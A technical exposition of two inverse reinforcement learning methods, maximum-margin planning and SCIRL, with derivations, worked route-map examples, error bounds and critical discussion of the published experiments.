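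In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed using an expert's routes to learn how to convert map features into costs. The learner receives several maps, each with its own terrain, start, goal and expert route. It looks for a single set of feature weights that makes the planner's lowest-cost routes agree with the expert's on every map. The planner can then use those weights on new maps with new goals.

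Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns policies for one MDP and treats the reward weights as a by-product, whereas maximum-margin planning is designed to learn the weights. Ratliff and colleagues also do not assume that the expert is maximising a reward. They use the MDP to describe which routes are possible, and they judge a cost function by how well it makes the planner imitate the expert over whole routes.

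### Structured prediction over routes

Structured prediction is supervised learning that outputs a whole object, such as a route or the grammatical structure of a sentence, rather than a single label. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes route learning as classification with infinitely many classes, one for each valid route from the origin to the destination. No program could score them all individually, but a planner can find the best one because routes consist of steps. Predicting separately whether the route crosses each cell would not work, because the cells have to form a connected route.

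The correspondence also allows inverse reinforcement learning algorithms to train parsers, which are programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. Neu and Szepesvári (2009) did this in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recovering some existing training methods and obtaining a new one.

Let e be the expert's route on a map and p any other route. Write f(p) for the total of each feature along p, so that its cost is w · f(p). The weights w now stand for costs, so high values are bad. The learner also needs a loss L(p), which measures how far p departs from the expert's route. The simplest choice is the number of cells on p that the expert did not visit. Maximum-margin planning looks for weights that satisfy

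w · f(e) ≤ w · f(p) − L(p) for every route p.

The expert's route must have a lower cost than each alternative, by a margin equal to the alternative's loss. This margin is small for a route that differs from the expert's in one cell and large for a completely different route. In Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program, the expert instead outscores every policy by the same margin t.

For the vehicle crossing the field, suppose that the 3 road cells on route M also lie on the expert's route R. Then M has a loss of 2 and G has a loss of 3. With a for the cost of a road cell and b for the cost of a grass cell, the conditions are

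6a ≤ 3a + 2b − 2, that is, 2b − 3a ≥ 2,

6a ≤ 3b − 3, that is, b − 2a ≥ 1.

The designer can choose any loss that is a sum over the steps of a route. Ratliff and colleagues had somewhat better results with a smoothed count, which gives only a small penalty to cells close to the expert's route. The smoothing allows for small errors in the demonstration, since an expert who draws a line on a satellite photo may easily be a cell or two off. When actions have random outcomes, the loss can instead penalise choosing a different action from the expert's, or entering states that the expert avoids.

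### Slack and the quadratic program

These conditions need two additions. As in Ng and Russell's program, scaling up the weights would widen any margin, so the learner looks for the shortest w that meets the conditions. Often, no w meets them all, because the expert was inconsistent or the features omit something. Each map i therefore gets a slack variable ζᵢ, which measures by how much the weights miss the margin on that map. With N maps, the problem becomes

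minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w · fᵢ(eᵢ) ≤ wᵢ(p) + ζᵢ for every map i and every route p,

where wᵢ(p) = w · fᵢ(p) − Lᵢ(p) is the cost of p on map i after subtracting its loss. The number λ sets how much the learner prefers small weights to a close fit. If each map offered only two possible outputs, this would be an ordinary support vector machine. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents the method as a generalisation of apprenticeship learning with slack and a margin that depends on the policy.

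The number of routes on a map grows exponentially with its size, so the learner can't list all these conditions. It doesn't have to, because if the condition holds for the route with the lowest wᵢ(p), it holds for all of them. To express that minimum with a manageable number of inequalities, Ratliff and colleagues introduced a value V(s) for each state, with a value of zero at the goal, and required

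V(s) ≤ w · φ(s, a) − l(s, a) + Σ (chance that a leads from s to s′) · V(s′)

for every state s and action a. The sum runs over the next states s′, φ(s, a) contains the features of taking a in s, and l(s, a) is that step's share of the loss. Any V that satisfies these inequalities is at most the lowest loss-augmented cost from each state to the goal, and the true lowest cost satisfies them too. The exponentially many conditions on a map are therefore equivalent to these inequalities together with

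w · f(e) ≤ V(start) + ζ.

The constraints are linear in w, V and ζ, with one inequality for each state and action on each map. The objective is quadratic in w, so this is a quadratic program that standard software can solve.

On large maps the program is still too big. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, illustrates the limits with a related task, labelling points in a laser scan as ground, shrubs, trees or buildings. Memory limits had restricted a commercial quadratic-programming solver to about 30,000 of the 20 million points. On the same training data, a simple iterative method matched the solver's best objective value in about 65 minutes, the same time reported for the solver, and a more elaborate version took about 15. The iterative method's memory use grows only linearly with the amount of data.

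### The hinge loss

The iterative method starts by eliminating the slack. At the best solution, each ζᵢ is exactly as large as the violation it has to cover, so the learner can substitute the violation for it. This leaves a function of w alone:

R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ w · fᵢ(eᵢ) − minₚ ( w · fᵢ(p) − Lᵢ(p) ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The expression in square brackets is a structured hinge loss. It is zero when the expert's route beats every alternative by the full margin, and it is never negative because the expert's route, with a loss of zero, is among the candidates. Subtracting a minimum of linear functions gives a maximum of linear functions, so the hinge loss is also convex and the search can't get stuck in a local minimum. The maximum-entropy model replaces the minimum with a smooth average over routes.

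The learner ultimately cares about L(p̂), where p̂ is the cheapest route under the learned costs, without any subtraction. The hinge loss is an upper bound on it:

w · f(e) − minₚ ( w · f(p) − L(p) )

≥ w · f(e) − w · f(p̂) + L(p̂)

≥ L(p̂).

The second line replaces the minimum with its value at the route p̂. The third holds because the cost of p̂ is no higher than that of the expert's route. Lowering the hinge loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the planner's route. L(p̂) itself is a poor target for optimisation because it stays constant as w changes until a different route has the lowest cost, and then it jumps.

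### Planning with loss-augmented costs

The function R has a kink, and therefore no gradient, wherever two routes tie for the minimum. At those points, the subgradient method uses the gradient of any one of the tied routes. Each round of maximum-margin planning has four steps.

1. On every map, compute the cost of each cell from its features, and subtract the cell's loss.
2. Run the planner on these loss-augmented costs to get a route p*.
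3. Compare how often the expert and p* visit each cell, and convert the differences into feature totals, f(e) − f(p*).
4. Update the weights to w − α( f(e) − f(p*) + λw ), averaging the feature differences over the maps.

α is the step size. Cells that both routes visit cancel out. The update raises the cost of features that appear more in the planner's route than in the expert's, and lowers the cost of features that appear more in the expert's. It needs only a route from the planner, so it works with any fast planning algorithm.

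Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of every route that departs from the demonstration. *Learning to Search*, a longer account of the method by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, calls this a handicap that makes the learner try harder during training. If the expert's route has the lowest cost even after the loss is subtracted from the alternatives, it will have the lowest cost by a margin when the loss is no longer subtracted.

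On the route map, suppose that α is 0.1, λ is negligible and the learner resets any negative cost to zero. The costs of road and grass both start at zero. After the subtraction, R costs 0, M costs −2 and G costs −3, so the planner takes G. The difference in features is (6, 0) − (0, 3) = (6, −3), and the update changes the weights to (−0.6, 0.3). Resetting the negative cost leaves road at 0 and grass at 0.3. The planner would now choose R without the subtraction, but with it G still costs 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, so the learner continues. Grass rises to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, where R is the cheapest route even after the subtraction and the updates stop. If λ is not negligible, its penalty then shrinks the weights until the planner takes G again, and with decreasing steps the cost of grass settles at 1.

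A handwriting recognition test suggests that the loss-scaled margin improves generalisation. In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff and colleagues trained three methods on 600 examples and tested them on 5,500, repeating this ten times. The method with the loss-scaled margin generalised noticeably better than the perceptron, which has no margin and quickly overfitted, and better than a method that used a margin of 1 for every wrong answer. Its average error was 0.20, statistically equivalent to that of an earlier, slower method, and all ten runs took 17 seconds in total.

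### Convergence and regret

The penalty on w makes R curve upwards in every direction, which gives it a single minimum w*. Ratliff and colleagues show that if the step size α is constant and at most 1/λ, the squared distance from w* after t rounds is at most

(1 − αλ)ᵗ · (initial squared distance) + αC²/λ,

where C is an upper bound on the length of the subgradients. With αλ = 0.01, the first term halves every 69 rounds. The second term does not shrink, so the guarantee takes the weights only to within some distance of w*. Smaller steps bring them closer but slow the approach. Steps that decrease in proportion to 1/t lead to w* itself, at a slower rate. Since the step sizes are fixed in advance, R can increase from one round to the next, and often does.

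The algorithm can also learn from maps that arrive one at a time. The learner sees a map, plans a route with its current weights, then sees the expert's route and updates. This setting needs no assumption that the maps are random samples. Suppose that some weights u would achieve the full margin on every map without slack. Ratliff and colleagues bound the total loss of the learner's routes over n maps by

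(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖u‖².

With the paper's choice of λ, the two terms are equal and the bound becomes 2‖u‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The published formula omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The total grows more slowly than the number of maps, so the average loss per map falls towards zero. If u has length 1, the bound on the average is 0.47 after 100 maps and 0.06 after 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the features in each state have length at most 1. But each update uses feature totals over whole routes, and the constants in the bound seem to require a limit on those totals as well. Scaling the features down would limit the totals, but it would also make u longer and so weaken the bound. The result also depends on the growing margin. If every wrong route had a loss of 1, however wrong it was, the bound would be much weaker and would depend on the size of the map.

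Perfect weights seldom exist for real demonstrations. The later paper on subgradient methods covers this case by adding the total hinge loss of the best fixed weights to the bound. The learner then does nearly as well as those weights, which may still do poorly. Ratliff and colleagues also prove that following approximate subgradients increases the average loss bound by only a constant factor. However, they found that an approximate planner does not produce quite the kind of approximation this proof requires, so the case for using one rests mainly on experiments.

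### Positive costs and prior knowledge

The robots used A*, a search algorithm that finds lowest-cost routes quickly by estimating the remaining cost from each cell to the goal. A* is guaranteed to find the best route only if this estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. A common estimate is the distance to the goal times the lowest cost of any cell, which guides the search only if that lowest cost is positive. If a route can circle through cells with negative cost, each lap lowers its total cost, so no lowest-cost route exists.

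Maximum-margin planning therefore adds a correction after each update. If all features are nonnegative, the learner can reset negative weights to zero or to a small positive floor. Alternatively, it can check every cell's cost and repeatedly correct the worst violation. A later family of algorithms, LEARCH (learning to search), adjusts the logarithm of the cost, so the cost is always positive. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) had already extended the method to nonlinear costs in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*.

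The discount can also push a positive cost below zero. When the Google Maps researchers ran maximum-margin planning as a baseline on real roads, they used margins of 0.1 to 0.3 per road segment and added a fixed bias of the margin plus 0.001, which keeps every cost positive after the margin is subtracted.

On the route map, these restrictions largely determine the learned costs. Without slack, the learner finds the shortest vector (a, b) that satisfies 2b − 3a ≥ 2 and b − 2a ≥ 1. If costs can be negative, this is the point on the line 2b − 3a = 2 closest to zero, (−6/13, 4/13), or about (−0.46, 0.31), which also satisfies the condition for G. The vehicle takes route R, but the costs reward it for every cell of road, so A* could not use them.

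If costs must be nonnegative, the smallest solution is (0, 1), which gives road a cost of zero, the same defect as in the answer from Ng and Russell's program. If road must cost at least 0.1, the condition for G gives b = 1 + 2 × 0.1, and the solution is (0.1, 1.2). Grass then costs 12 times as much as road, while the true ratio is 3.

Ratliff and colleagues suggest three further ways to use prior knowledge. The designer can require one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another, give a high loss to cells known to be bad, or penalise the distance of w from an initial guess instead of from zero. As an example of the third, suppose the designer guesses costs of 1 for road and 2 for grass. R and G tie under this guess, and the closest costs that satisfy the margins are 0.6 for road and 2.2 for grass.

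A second demonstration can have the same effect. On the map from the first section, where the choice is between 10 cells of road and 3 of grass, an expert with the true costs takes the grass. The road has a loss of 10, so the new condition is 3b ≤ 10a − 10. Together with b ≥ 2a + 1, this gives a ≥ 3.25, and the smallest solution is (3.25, 7.5).

| What the learner has besides the first demonstration | Road cost | Grass cost | Grass cost ÷ road cost |
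|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.46 | 0.31 | (road is rewarded) |
| Costs must be nonnegative | 0 | 1 | (road is free) |
| Road must cost at least 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 |
| A guess of (1, 2) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| A second map | 3.25 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

All five solutions reproduce the expert's choice on the first map with the required margin. On the second map, the first four would take the road, which is slightly worse there. Only the last solution gets both maps right, and it does so without a floor or a guess. The first demonstration allows a wide range of ratios, and within that range the preference for small weights and whatever the designer adds determine the learned costs. A small floor added just to keep A* running can therefore change the ratio more than the data do. Maps where the expert makes the opposite choice are much more informative than repeated examples of the same choice.

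The units of the features matter for the same reason. A feature with larger numbers can influence the cost with a smaller weight, so the penalty on w favours it. If the designer counts grass in half-cells, the unrestricted solution's costs per whole cell change from −0.46 for road and 0.31 for grass to −0.24 and 0.64. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity in *Learning to Search* as a weakness of the original linear method.

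### The satellite and laser experiments

The first experiments in 2006 tested whether the method could learn different behaviour from the same kind of map. The maps were grids in which the vehicle could move from each cell to any of its eight neighbours. Ratliff and colleagues took the features from a single overhead satellite image. They sorted its pixels into five colour classes and added blurred versions to show what was nearby. They trained the planner on one example route and tested it on a different region.

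One example route followed a road, and the planner trained on it also followed roads in the new region. The other example quickly left the road and continued under the trees, as if the driver wanted to stay hidden, and the planner trained on it kept to the trees. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues explain on their project page, *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, that a user gives such a demonstration by drawing a path on the image. The evidence from this experiment is purely qualitative, consisting of pictures of the routes and the learned cost maps. It shows that one example can be enough to select between two simple styles, but the experiment does not measure how reliably this works.

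The second data set came from a helicopter that scanned the ground with a laser. Its features included the average and variation of elevation, reflectivity and colour in each cell, along with measures of local shape. In new regions, the learned routes often matched the expert's closely. Where they didn't, the learned routes still avoided buildings and grass and kept to the roads. The routes planned with loss-augmented costs were generally worse than the final ones, as expected, because loss augmentation deliberately makes it harder to reproduce the expert's route during training. These observations also come from pictures of typical results.

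Ratliff and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on the laser data. The first, a form of behavioural cloning, was a classifier that predicted which neighbouring cell the expert would enter next. They gave it the same local features, plus the distance and direction to the goal, since it had no planner. It predicted 70% to 85% of the expert's moves correctly, but the resulting routes were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only about 4% of the time. The researchers had difficulty designing good features for the classifier, so better ones might have narrowed the gap with maximum-margin planning.

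For the other comparison, a trainer labelled regions of the map as having low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned to predict those costs from the features. These labels gave the learner far more explicit information than a few routes would. The trainer knew the planner well, revised the labels after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps that maximum-margin planning learned. The regression's cost maps looked right, but the routes planned from them were significantly worse.

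The route example suggests why a plausible cost map can fail. Costs of 1 for road and 1.9 for grass are in the correct order, but they give G a lower total cost than R, 5.7 against 6. A person can easily rank terrain types, but the planner depends on the exact ratios between their costs, and small differences add up over a long route. Maximum-margin planning adjusts these ratios until the planner reproduces the demonstrated routes.

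The main quantitative result is the comparison with hand-labelled costs. A graph shows that the loss of maximum-margin planning on unseen maps ends up below that of the regression during training. For the classifier, the researchers report only that its loss was much larger than either. They did not compare the method with apprenticeship learning, so the experiments support learning costs through a planner but provide no evidence that this works better than matching feature expectations.

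### Does feature matching need stronger assumptions?

Ratliff and colleagues instead argued for their approach by analogy with generative and discriminative learning. A generative spam filter models how people write spam and ordinary messages, whereas a discriminative one learns only to tell them apart. The generative filter can be used to answer more questions but relies on stronger assumptions. In the same way, they argued, feature matching is for cases where the expert acts almost optimally in an MDP and the learner can nearly match the expert's feature expectations, whereas maximum-margin planning only tries to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

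The claim about optimality misdescribes Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which holds however good or bad the expert is. Ratliff and colleagues also say that matching makes the learner "near-optimal for every cost function linear in the features", and they treat this as a sign of strong assumptions. But the learner is near-optimal only if the expert is, and the fact that it performs as well as the expert is a result of the method, not an assumption.

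The objection about matching is stronger. If the expert acts in the learner's MDP, a match always exists, because the expert's own policy matches exactly. But a real vehicle doesn't move from cell to cell on a grid. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues make the objection more carefully, writing that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrated feature counts. The learner then has to mix policies, which can make its behaviour hard to predict. Maximum-margin planning, by contrast, always returns one cost function and one deterministic policy.

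Maximum-margin planning's guarantees hold for any demonstrations, but they are useful only if a single cost function makes the expert's routes clearly better than the alternatives. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) criticises the method on the grounds that such a cost function often doesn't exist, either because the expert is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out part of the situation.

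*Principles of Robot Autonomy* credits the slack variables with producing an informative reward even from imperfect demonstrations. The route map provides a counterexample. Suppose that the expert takes M, both alternatives have a loss of 3, and costs can't be negative. The slack must then satisfy

ζ ≥ 3 − 3a + 2b (from R) and ζ ≥ 3 + 3a − b (from G).

Adding two fifths of the first inequality to three fifths of the second gives ζ ≥ 3 + 0.6a + 0.2b. Any positive cost increases both the slack and the penalty on w, so the best solution sets both surfaces' costs to zero. The method therefore learns nothing from the demonstrations, whereas feature matching would at least have reproduced the expert's average use of road and grass.

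The two approaches make different assumptions, and neither set is simply weaker. Feature matching requires a model in which the learner can reproduce the expert's average behaviour. Maximum-margin planning does not require this, but it needs demonstrations that a single deterministic planner can roughly imitate, and a designer who can specify the loss.

The algorithms are also closer than the analogy suggests. When maximum-margin planning runs on a single map with no loss, no penalty on w, no restriction on the signs of the costs and a constant step size, each round adds a multiple of f(p*) − f(e) to the costs. After T rounds, the reward weights (the negated costs) are proportional to the expert's features minus the average features of the routes so far. Syed's simplified version of apprenticeship learning uses the same weights, so the two algorithms generate the same sequence of policies.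 Apprenticeship learning then mixes these policies to match the expert on that map, whereas maximum-margin planning adds a margin and keeps the weights, which it can apply to a map the expert has never seen.

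## Structured classification: finding a reward without solving the forward problem

Each round of maximum-margin planning runs a planner on every map, and each round of apprenticeship learning finds the best policy for the latest guess at the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) attributes the heavy computation of maximum-margin and probabilistic methods to this repeated forward solving. If the dynamics are unknown, forward solving also takes a lot of data, because the solver needs information about what happens under policies the expert never followed.

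*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduced SCIRL, a method that never solves the forward problem while it learns. Like behavioural cloning, SCIRL trains a classifier with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. But it uses the expert's feature expectations as the classifier's features, so the learned weights are also reward weights.

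### Scores and action values

Many classifiers score each possible label and choose the one with the highest score. When the labels are actions and the score is linear, the score function is w · ψ(s, a), where ψ(s, a) is a list of features of taking action a in state s.

An optimal policy has the same form as the classifier's rule. The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it chooses has the highest action value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls the classifier's rule "curiously reminiscent" of the optimal policy's, and derives two algorithms from the resemblance.

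For SCIRL, the link is the linear reward. Let μ_E(s, a) be the feature expectations of an agent that starts in s, takes a, and then follows the expert's policy. By the same steps as for the value of a policy in the first section,

Q(s, a) = w · μ_E(s, a),

except that there is now a separate vector for every state and first action. Setting ψ(s, a) = μ_E(s, a) makes the classifier's score equal to the expert's action value under the reward w · φ(s). If the classifier then predicts the expert's actions correctly in every state, the expert's policy is optimal for that reward.

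An ordinary classifier might learn to brake when the car ahead is close, but its features describe only the present situation, not where braking leads. The vector μ_E(s, a) summarises what follows the action, so a classifier that uses it can relate the expert's choice to its long-run consequences.

### The SCIRL algorithm

SCIRL has four steps.

1. Record the expert's actions a₁, …, a_N in the states s₁, …, s_N.
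2. Estimate μ_E(sᵢ, a) for every action a in each of these states.
3. Train a linear classifier on the recorded states and actions, with the estimates as its features.
4. Return the reward r(s) = w · φ(s), where w is the classifier's weight vector.

Any classifier that maximises a linear score will do. Klein and colleagues used a large-margin classifier, which minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ maxₐ ( w · μ_E(sᵢ, a) + L(sᵢ, a) ) − w · μ_E(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

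The loss L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other, so the expert's action has to score at least 1 higher than every other action. The subgradient method from the last section minimises this function, with actions in place of routes.

Maximum-margin planning minimises almost the same expression, but its inputs are entire MDPs and its labels are entire policies, so it needs a planner to find the best alternative. In SCIRL, the alternatives are the other actions available in one state. For a car with five actions and 400 recorded states, a full pass through the data compares 2,000 scores.

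SCIRL can manage with so few comparisons because it considers only single departures from the expert's policy, after which the expert takes over again. Ng and Russell's theorem rests on the same comparisons. In their notation, the difference between the feature expectations of the expert's action a₁ and another action a is the matrix

γ(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹Φ,

with one row per state, where Φ lists the features of every state. Multiplying by w turns Φw into the reward vector r, and requiring the result to be nonnegative gives Ng and Russell's inequality. With exact feature expectations, SCIRL therefore imposes their conditions in the demonstrated states only, adds a margin, and tolerates some violations. It doesn't check the states that are missing from the demonstrations.

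The route example has a single decision, at the start, which commits the vehicle to one of the three routes. The exact feature expectations of the three actions are the cell counts (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3). Let w₁ and w₂ be the rewards of a road cell and a grass cell, which are negative if the cells are costly. A margin of 1 requires

6w₁ ≥ 3w₁ + 2w₂ + 1, that is, 3w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1,

6w₁ ≥ 3w₂ + 1, that is, 6w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1.

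The shortest vector that satisfies both is (3/13, −2/13), or about (0.23, −0.15). Maximum-margin planning without a limit on the costs gave −0.46 for road and 0.31 for grass. Negated to give rewards, these costs are exactly twice SCIRL's weights. Only the comparison with route M matters in either method, and maximum-margin planning required a margin of 2 for it. Apart from this factor of 2, SCIRL finds the same reward without a planner, and it shares the defect of rewarding the vehicle for every cell of road.

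### The error bound term by term

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward if the classifier and the feature expectations are accurate. Let the shortfall in a state be the difference between the best possible value there and the expert's value, both under the learned reward. Averaged over the states that the expert visits in the long run, the shortfall is at most

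C/(1 − γ) · ( ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖r‖/(1 − γ) ),

where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward in any state.

The classification error ε_c is the probability that the classifier chooses a different action from the expert in a new state drawn from the expert's state distribution, so it can be above zero even when the classifier fits the training data perfectly. It also depends on the features φ. If no reward linear in φ explains the expert's choices, no weights can make ε_c small.

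The term ε_Q comes from errors in the feature expectations. An error in μ_E(s, a) changes the score of a by w times that error. ε_Q is the difference between the largest and smallest of these changes over the actions in a state, averaged over states. An error that shifts all the scores in a state equally does not matter, because it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

These two terms limit how much an agent could gain by departing from the expert's policy for one step. The classifier chooses the action with the highest estimated score, so another action can be better only if the estimates are wrong, and on average it gains at most ε_Q over the classifier's choice. The classifier's choice can beat the expert's only where the two differ, which happens in a share ε_c of the states. In those states it gains at most 2γ‖r‖/(1 − γ). An optimal policy can depart from the expert's at every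 step, and summing the discounted gains gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The remaining factor, C, is the concentration coefficient. It accounts for the fact that an optimal policy may spend its time in states that the expert rarely visits, where the averages above provide little information. For each t, the proof starts from the expert's long-run distribution over states and compares the chance of being in a state after t steps with the expert's long-run chance of being there. It takes the largest ratio between the two over all states and all sequences of t policies. C is the average of these largest ratios over t, with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ. It is at least 1, and infinite if any policy can reach a state that the expert never visits.

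The robot with the corridor and the charging dock shows how large C can become. The expert stays at the dock, so its long-run chance of being in the corridor is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose instead that 1% of all moves end in the wrong place. The expert then spends 1% of its time in the corridor, whereas a policy that always heads for the corridor spends 99% of its time there. The ratio is 99, and with γ = 0.9, C is about 89. For rewards no larger than 1, the classifier would have to err in fewer than one in 1,600 states for the bound to fall below 10, the highest value any policy can have. The bound is therefore weakest for an expert that reliably stays in good states, and it is mainly useful for identifying which errors matter.

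The theorem also bounds only one of two measures of success, which is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward. A user usually wants to know the other, which is how well an agent trained on the learned reward does under the expert's reward. Klein's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, uses the first measure for the theory and the second for the experiments. On the route map, the expert is optimal under the weights (0.23, −0.15), so the shortfall is zero. On the second map from the first section, however, a vehicle following those weights would stay on the road, whereas the expert crosses the grass.

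### Does the zero reward satisfy the theorem?

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the expert's shortfall is zero and the theorem holds trivially. The theorem might therefore seem to be no evidence for SCIRL.

Klein and colleagues reply that the weights come from training a classifier, which would not produce w = 0. With zero weights, all actions have the same score, so classification is reduced to guessing, which is wrong 80% of the time with five actions. They call this the worst possible error. That is not quite right, since a classifier can do worse than guessing, but no sensible training procedure would return zero weights if the features allowed a lower error. The same reply applies to constant rewards, which also make all the actions tie when the feature expectations are exact.

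The reply doesn't apply to rewards that separate the actions in the right order. On the route map, every grass-to-road cost ratio above 2 gives zero classification error. Klein and colleagues claim only that the method "somehow allows disambiguating" the problem, at least enough to avoid trivial answers. The penalty on w determines which nontrivial reward is chosen, as it does in maximum-margin planning.

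### Estimating the expert's feature expectations

SCIRL evaluates only the expert's policy instead of solving many forward problems. Each entry of the feature expectation μ_E(s, a) is the expert's action value when the reward is the corresponding feature alone, so any method for estimating action values can also estimate feature expectations.

If the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's whole policy, it can compute all the vectors exactly. For action a, they are the rows of

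Φ + γPₐ(I − γP₁)⁻¹Φ.

Most of the work is in inverting a matrix, and the inverse is the same for every feature and action. The whole method therefore takes about as much computation as evaluating one policy for one reward.

Temporal-difference learning needs only recorded transitions. The feature expectations at one step must equal the current features plus γ times the feature expectations at the next step. One temporal-difference algorithm, LSTD-μ, approximates μ_E(s, a) by a linear function of a second set of features and finds the coefficients that best satisfy this condition, again with one matrix inverse for all the features. The data must include some actions that the expert would not take, and the learner must know what the expert would do afterwards. One way to collect such data is to disturb the expert at random during the demonstration.

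Klein tested whether estimating feature expectations in this way takes much data, using the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The learner ran an iterative apprenticeship learning algorithm on 100 expert transitions, about 10 seconds of balancing, plus a varying number of random transitions. One version estimated the feature expectations with LSTD-μ, and the other obtained them almost exactly from a simulator. Over 100 runs, adding random transitions improved both versions at the same rate. Klein concludes that the forward solver limits such algorithms, because LSTD-μ needs less data than the solver needs to find a good policy.

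This result supports removing the solver from the learning loop. But SCIRL returns a reward, and an agent still has to solve the forward problem once to act on it. Klein treats that step as a separate problem, although it requires the data that SCIRL does not need.

With a simulator, the learner can also estimate the vectors from simulated runs, called rollouts. It puts the agent in a recorded state, makes it take a given action and then follow the expert's policy, and averages the discounted features over K runs. The classifier uses only the recorded states, so this takes K runs for each action in each of those states. With K = 10, the car example above would take 20,000 runs.

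### The heuristic for untried actions

Often the learner has nothing except the demonstrations. They show what happened after the expert's actions but not what would have happened after any others. For these, Klein and colleagues propose a guess:

μ_E(s, any other action) = γ · μ_E(s, the expert's action).

The assumption is that a wrong action only delays the expert by one step, during which no features accumulate. Klein compares this to a driving-school car in which a passenger briefly nudges the wheel and the expert immediately corrects it. In the simplest version, the learner also estimates μ_E for the expert's own actions from a single recorded trajectory, by adding up the discounted features from each state to the end of the recording. These sums are noisy when the dynamics are random, and sums for states near the end have few terms.

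The theorem gives no guarantee here, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge, because the guess can be wrong by any amount. Klein expects the guess to fail where a small mistake leads to a failure the expert cannot recover from.

The route map is such a case, since a vehicle that has chosen G can't return to the start and take R. With γ = 0.9 in the heuristic, routes M and G both appear to have feature expectations of 0.9 × (6, 0) = (5.4, 0). The two conditions become one,

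6w₁ ≥ 5.4w₁ + 1,

and the shortest solution is (1.67, 0). The vehicle gets a reward of 1.67 per road cell, and grass has no effect, because the demonstration contains no grass. The route is still R, but only because R has the most road.

The heuristic also rules out the true reward. With rewards of −1 for road and −3 for grass, R has a score of −6 and the two alternatives have a score of 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4, so the expert's choice comes last. Whenever the expert's total reward is negative, postponing it raises the score. The heuristic therefore suits tasks in which the expert accumulates positive rewards, but not path planning with costs.

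In general, the heuristic gives the expert's action a lead of (1 − γ) w · μ_E(s, a₁) over every alternative. This lead depends only on the states in the recorded trajectory, so the expert's actions matter only through the states they led to. If the features are nonnegative, the learned weights are too, because they are a sum of the estimated feature expectations with nonnegative coefficients. The learner can then assign positive rewards to features the expert encountered, but it can't assign negative rewards to those the expert avoided.

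The answer to the zero-reward objection no longer covers constant rewards either. Suppose that the robot's demonstration starts in the corridor and continues at the dock for a long time, with one feature for each place and γ = 0.9. The feature expectations (corridor first) are (1, 9) from the corridor and (0, 10) from the dock. The heuristic's conditions are then

0.1 (r(corridor) + 9 r(dock)) ≥ 1 and r(dock) ≥ 1.

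A reward of 1 in both places satisfies them, but it makes every policy optimal. The preference for small weights gives a better answer, 0.12 for the corridor and 1.10 for the dock. With the heuristic, SCIRL mostly rewards the states where the expert spends its time, which works when the reward is in those states.

### The highway and mountain-car experiments

Klein and colleagues tested this last version, with single-trajectory estimates and the heuristic, in a driving simulator. The car drives on a busy three-lane highway with random traffic and can move left or right, accelerate, brake or keep its speed. The expert follows the optimal policy for a hand-written reward that includes a bonus for speed, a penalty for leaving the road and a larger penalty for collisions. There are 729 features, one for each combination of 9 positions for the car, 3 by 9 positions for the nearest other car and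 3 speeds. Klein and colleagues chose these features because they carry little information. They note that with the features in Syed and Schapire's simulator, even random positive weights gave acceptable driving.

The learner received n trajectories of n steps each from random starting states, with n between 3 and 20, for a total of 9 to 400 transitions. Klein and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times and scored every policy by its average value under the expert's reward over all starting states. They also trained a plain classifier on the same data and features, and ran the projection method for 70 rounds with the exact dynamics and an exact solver.

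SCIRL matched the projection method after about 100 transitions, and both came close to the expert. The plain classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL with about ten. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions took roughly a hundredth of the time the projection method needed, though Klein and colleagues published no exact timings.

SCIRL compares impressively with the projection method because it learned its reward from far less information. However, the speedup covers only the search for the reward. Solving a final forward problem takes about as long as one of the projection method's 70 rounds, and including it would reduce the speedup to perhaps fortyfold.

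The comparison with the classifier is less informative. Each state of the simulator has its own feature, so the plain classifier is effectively a table with one entry for each of the 3,645 state-action pairs. In a state missing from the demonstrations, all five entries are zero and the classifier can only guess. The agent with SCIRL's reward could plan in such states because the evaluation supplied a solver and the full dynamics. Piot, Geist and Pietquin found in *Learning from Demonstrations* that, on randomly generated MDPs, the advantage over classification depends strongly on the expert's reward.

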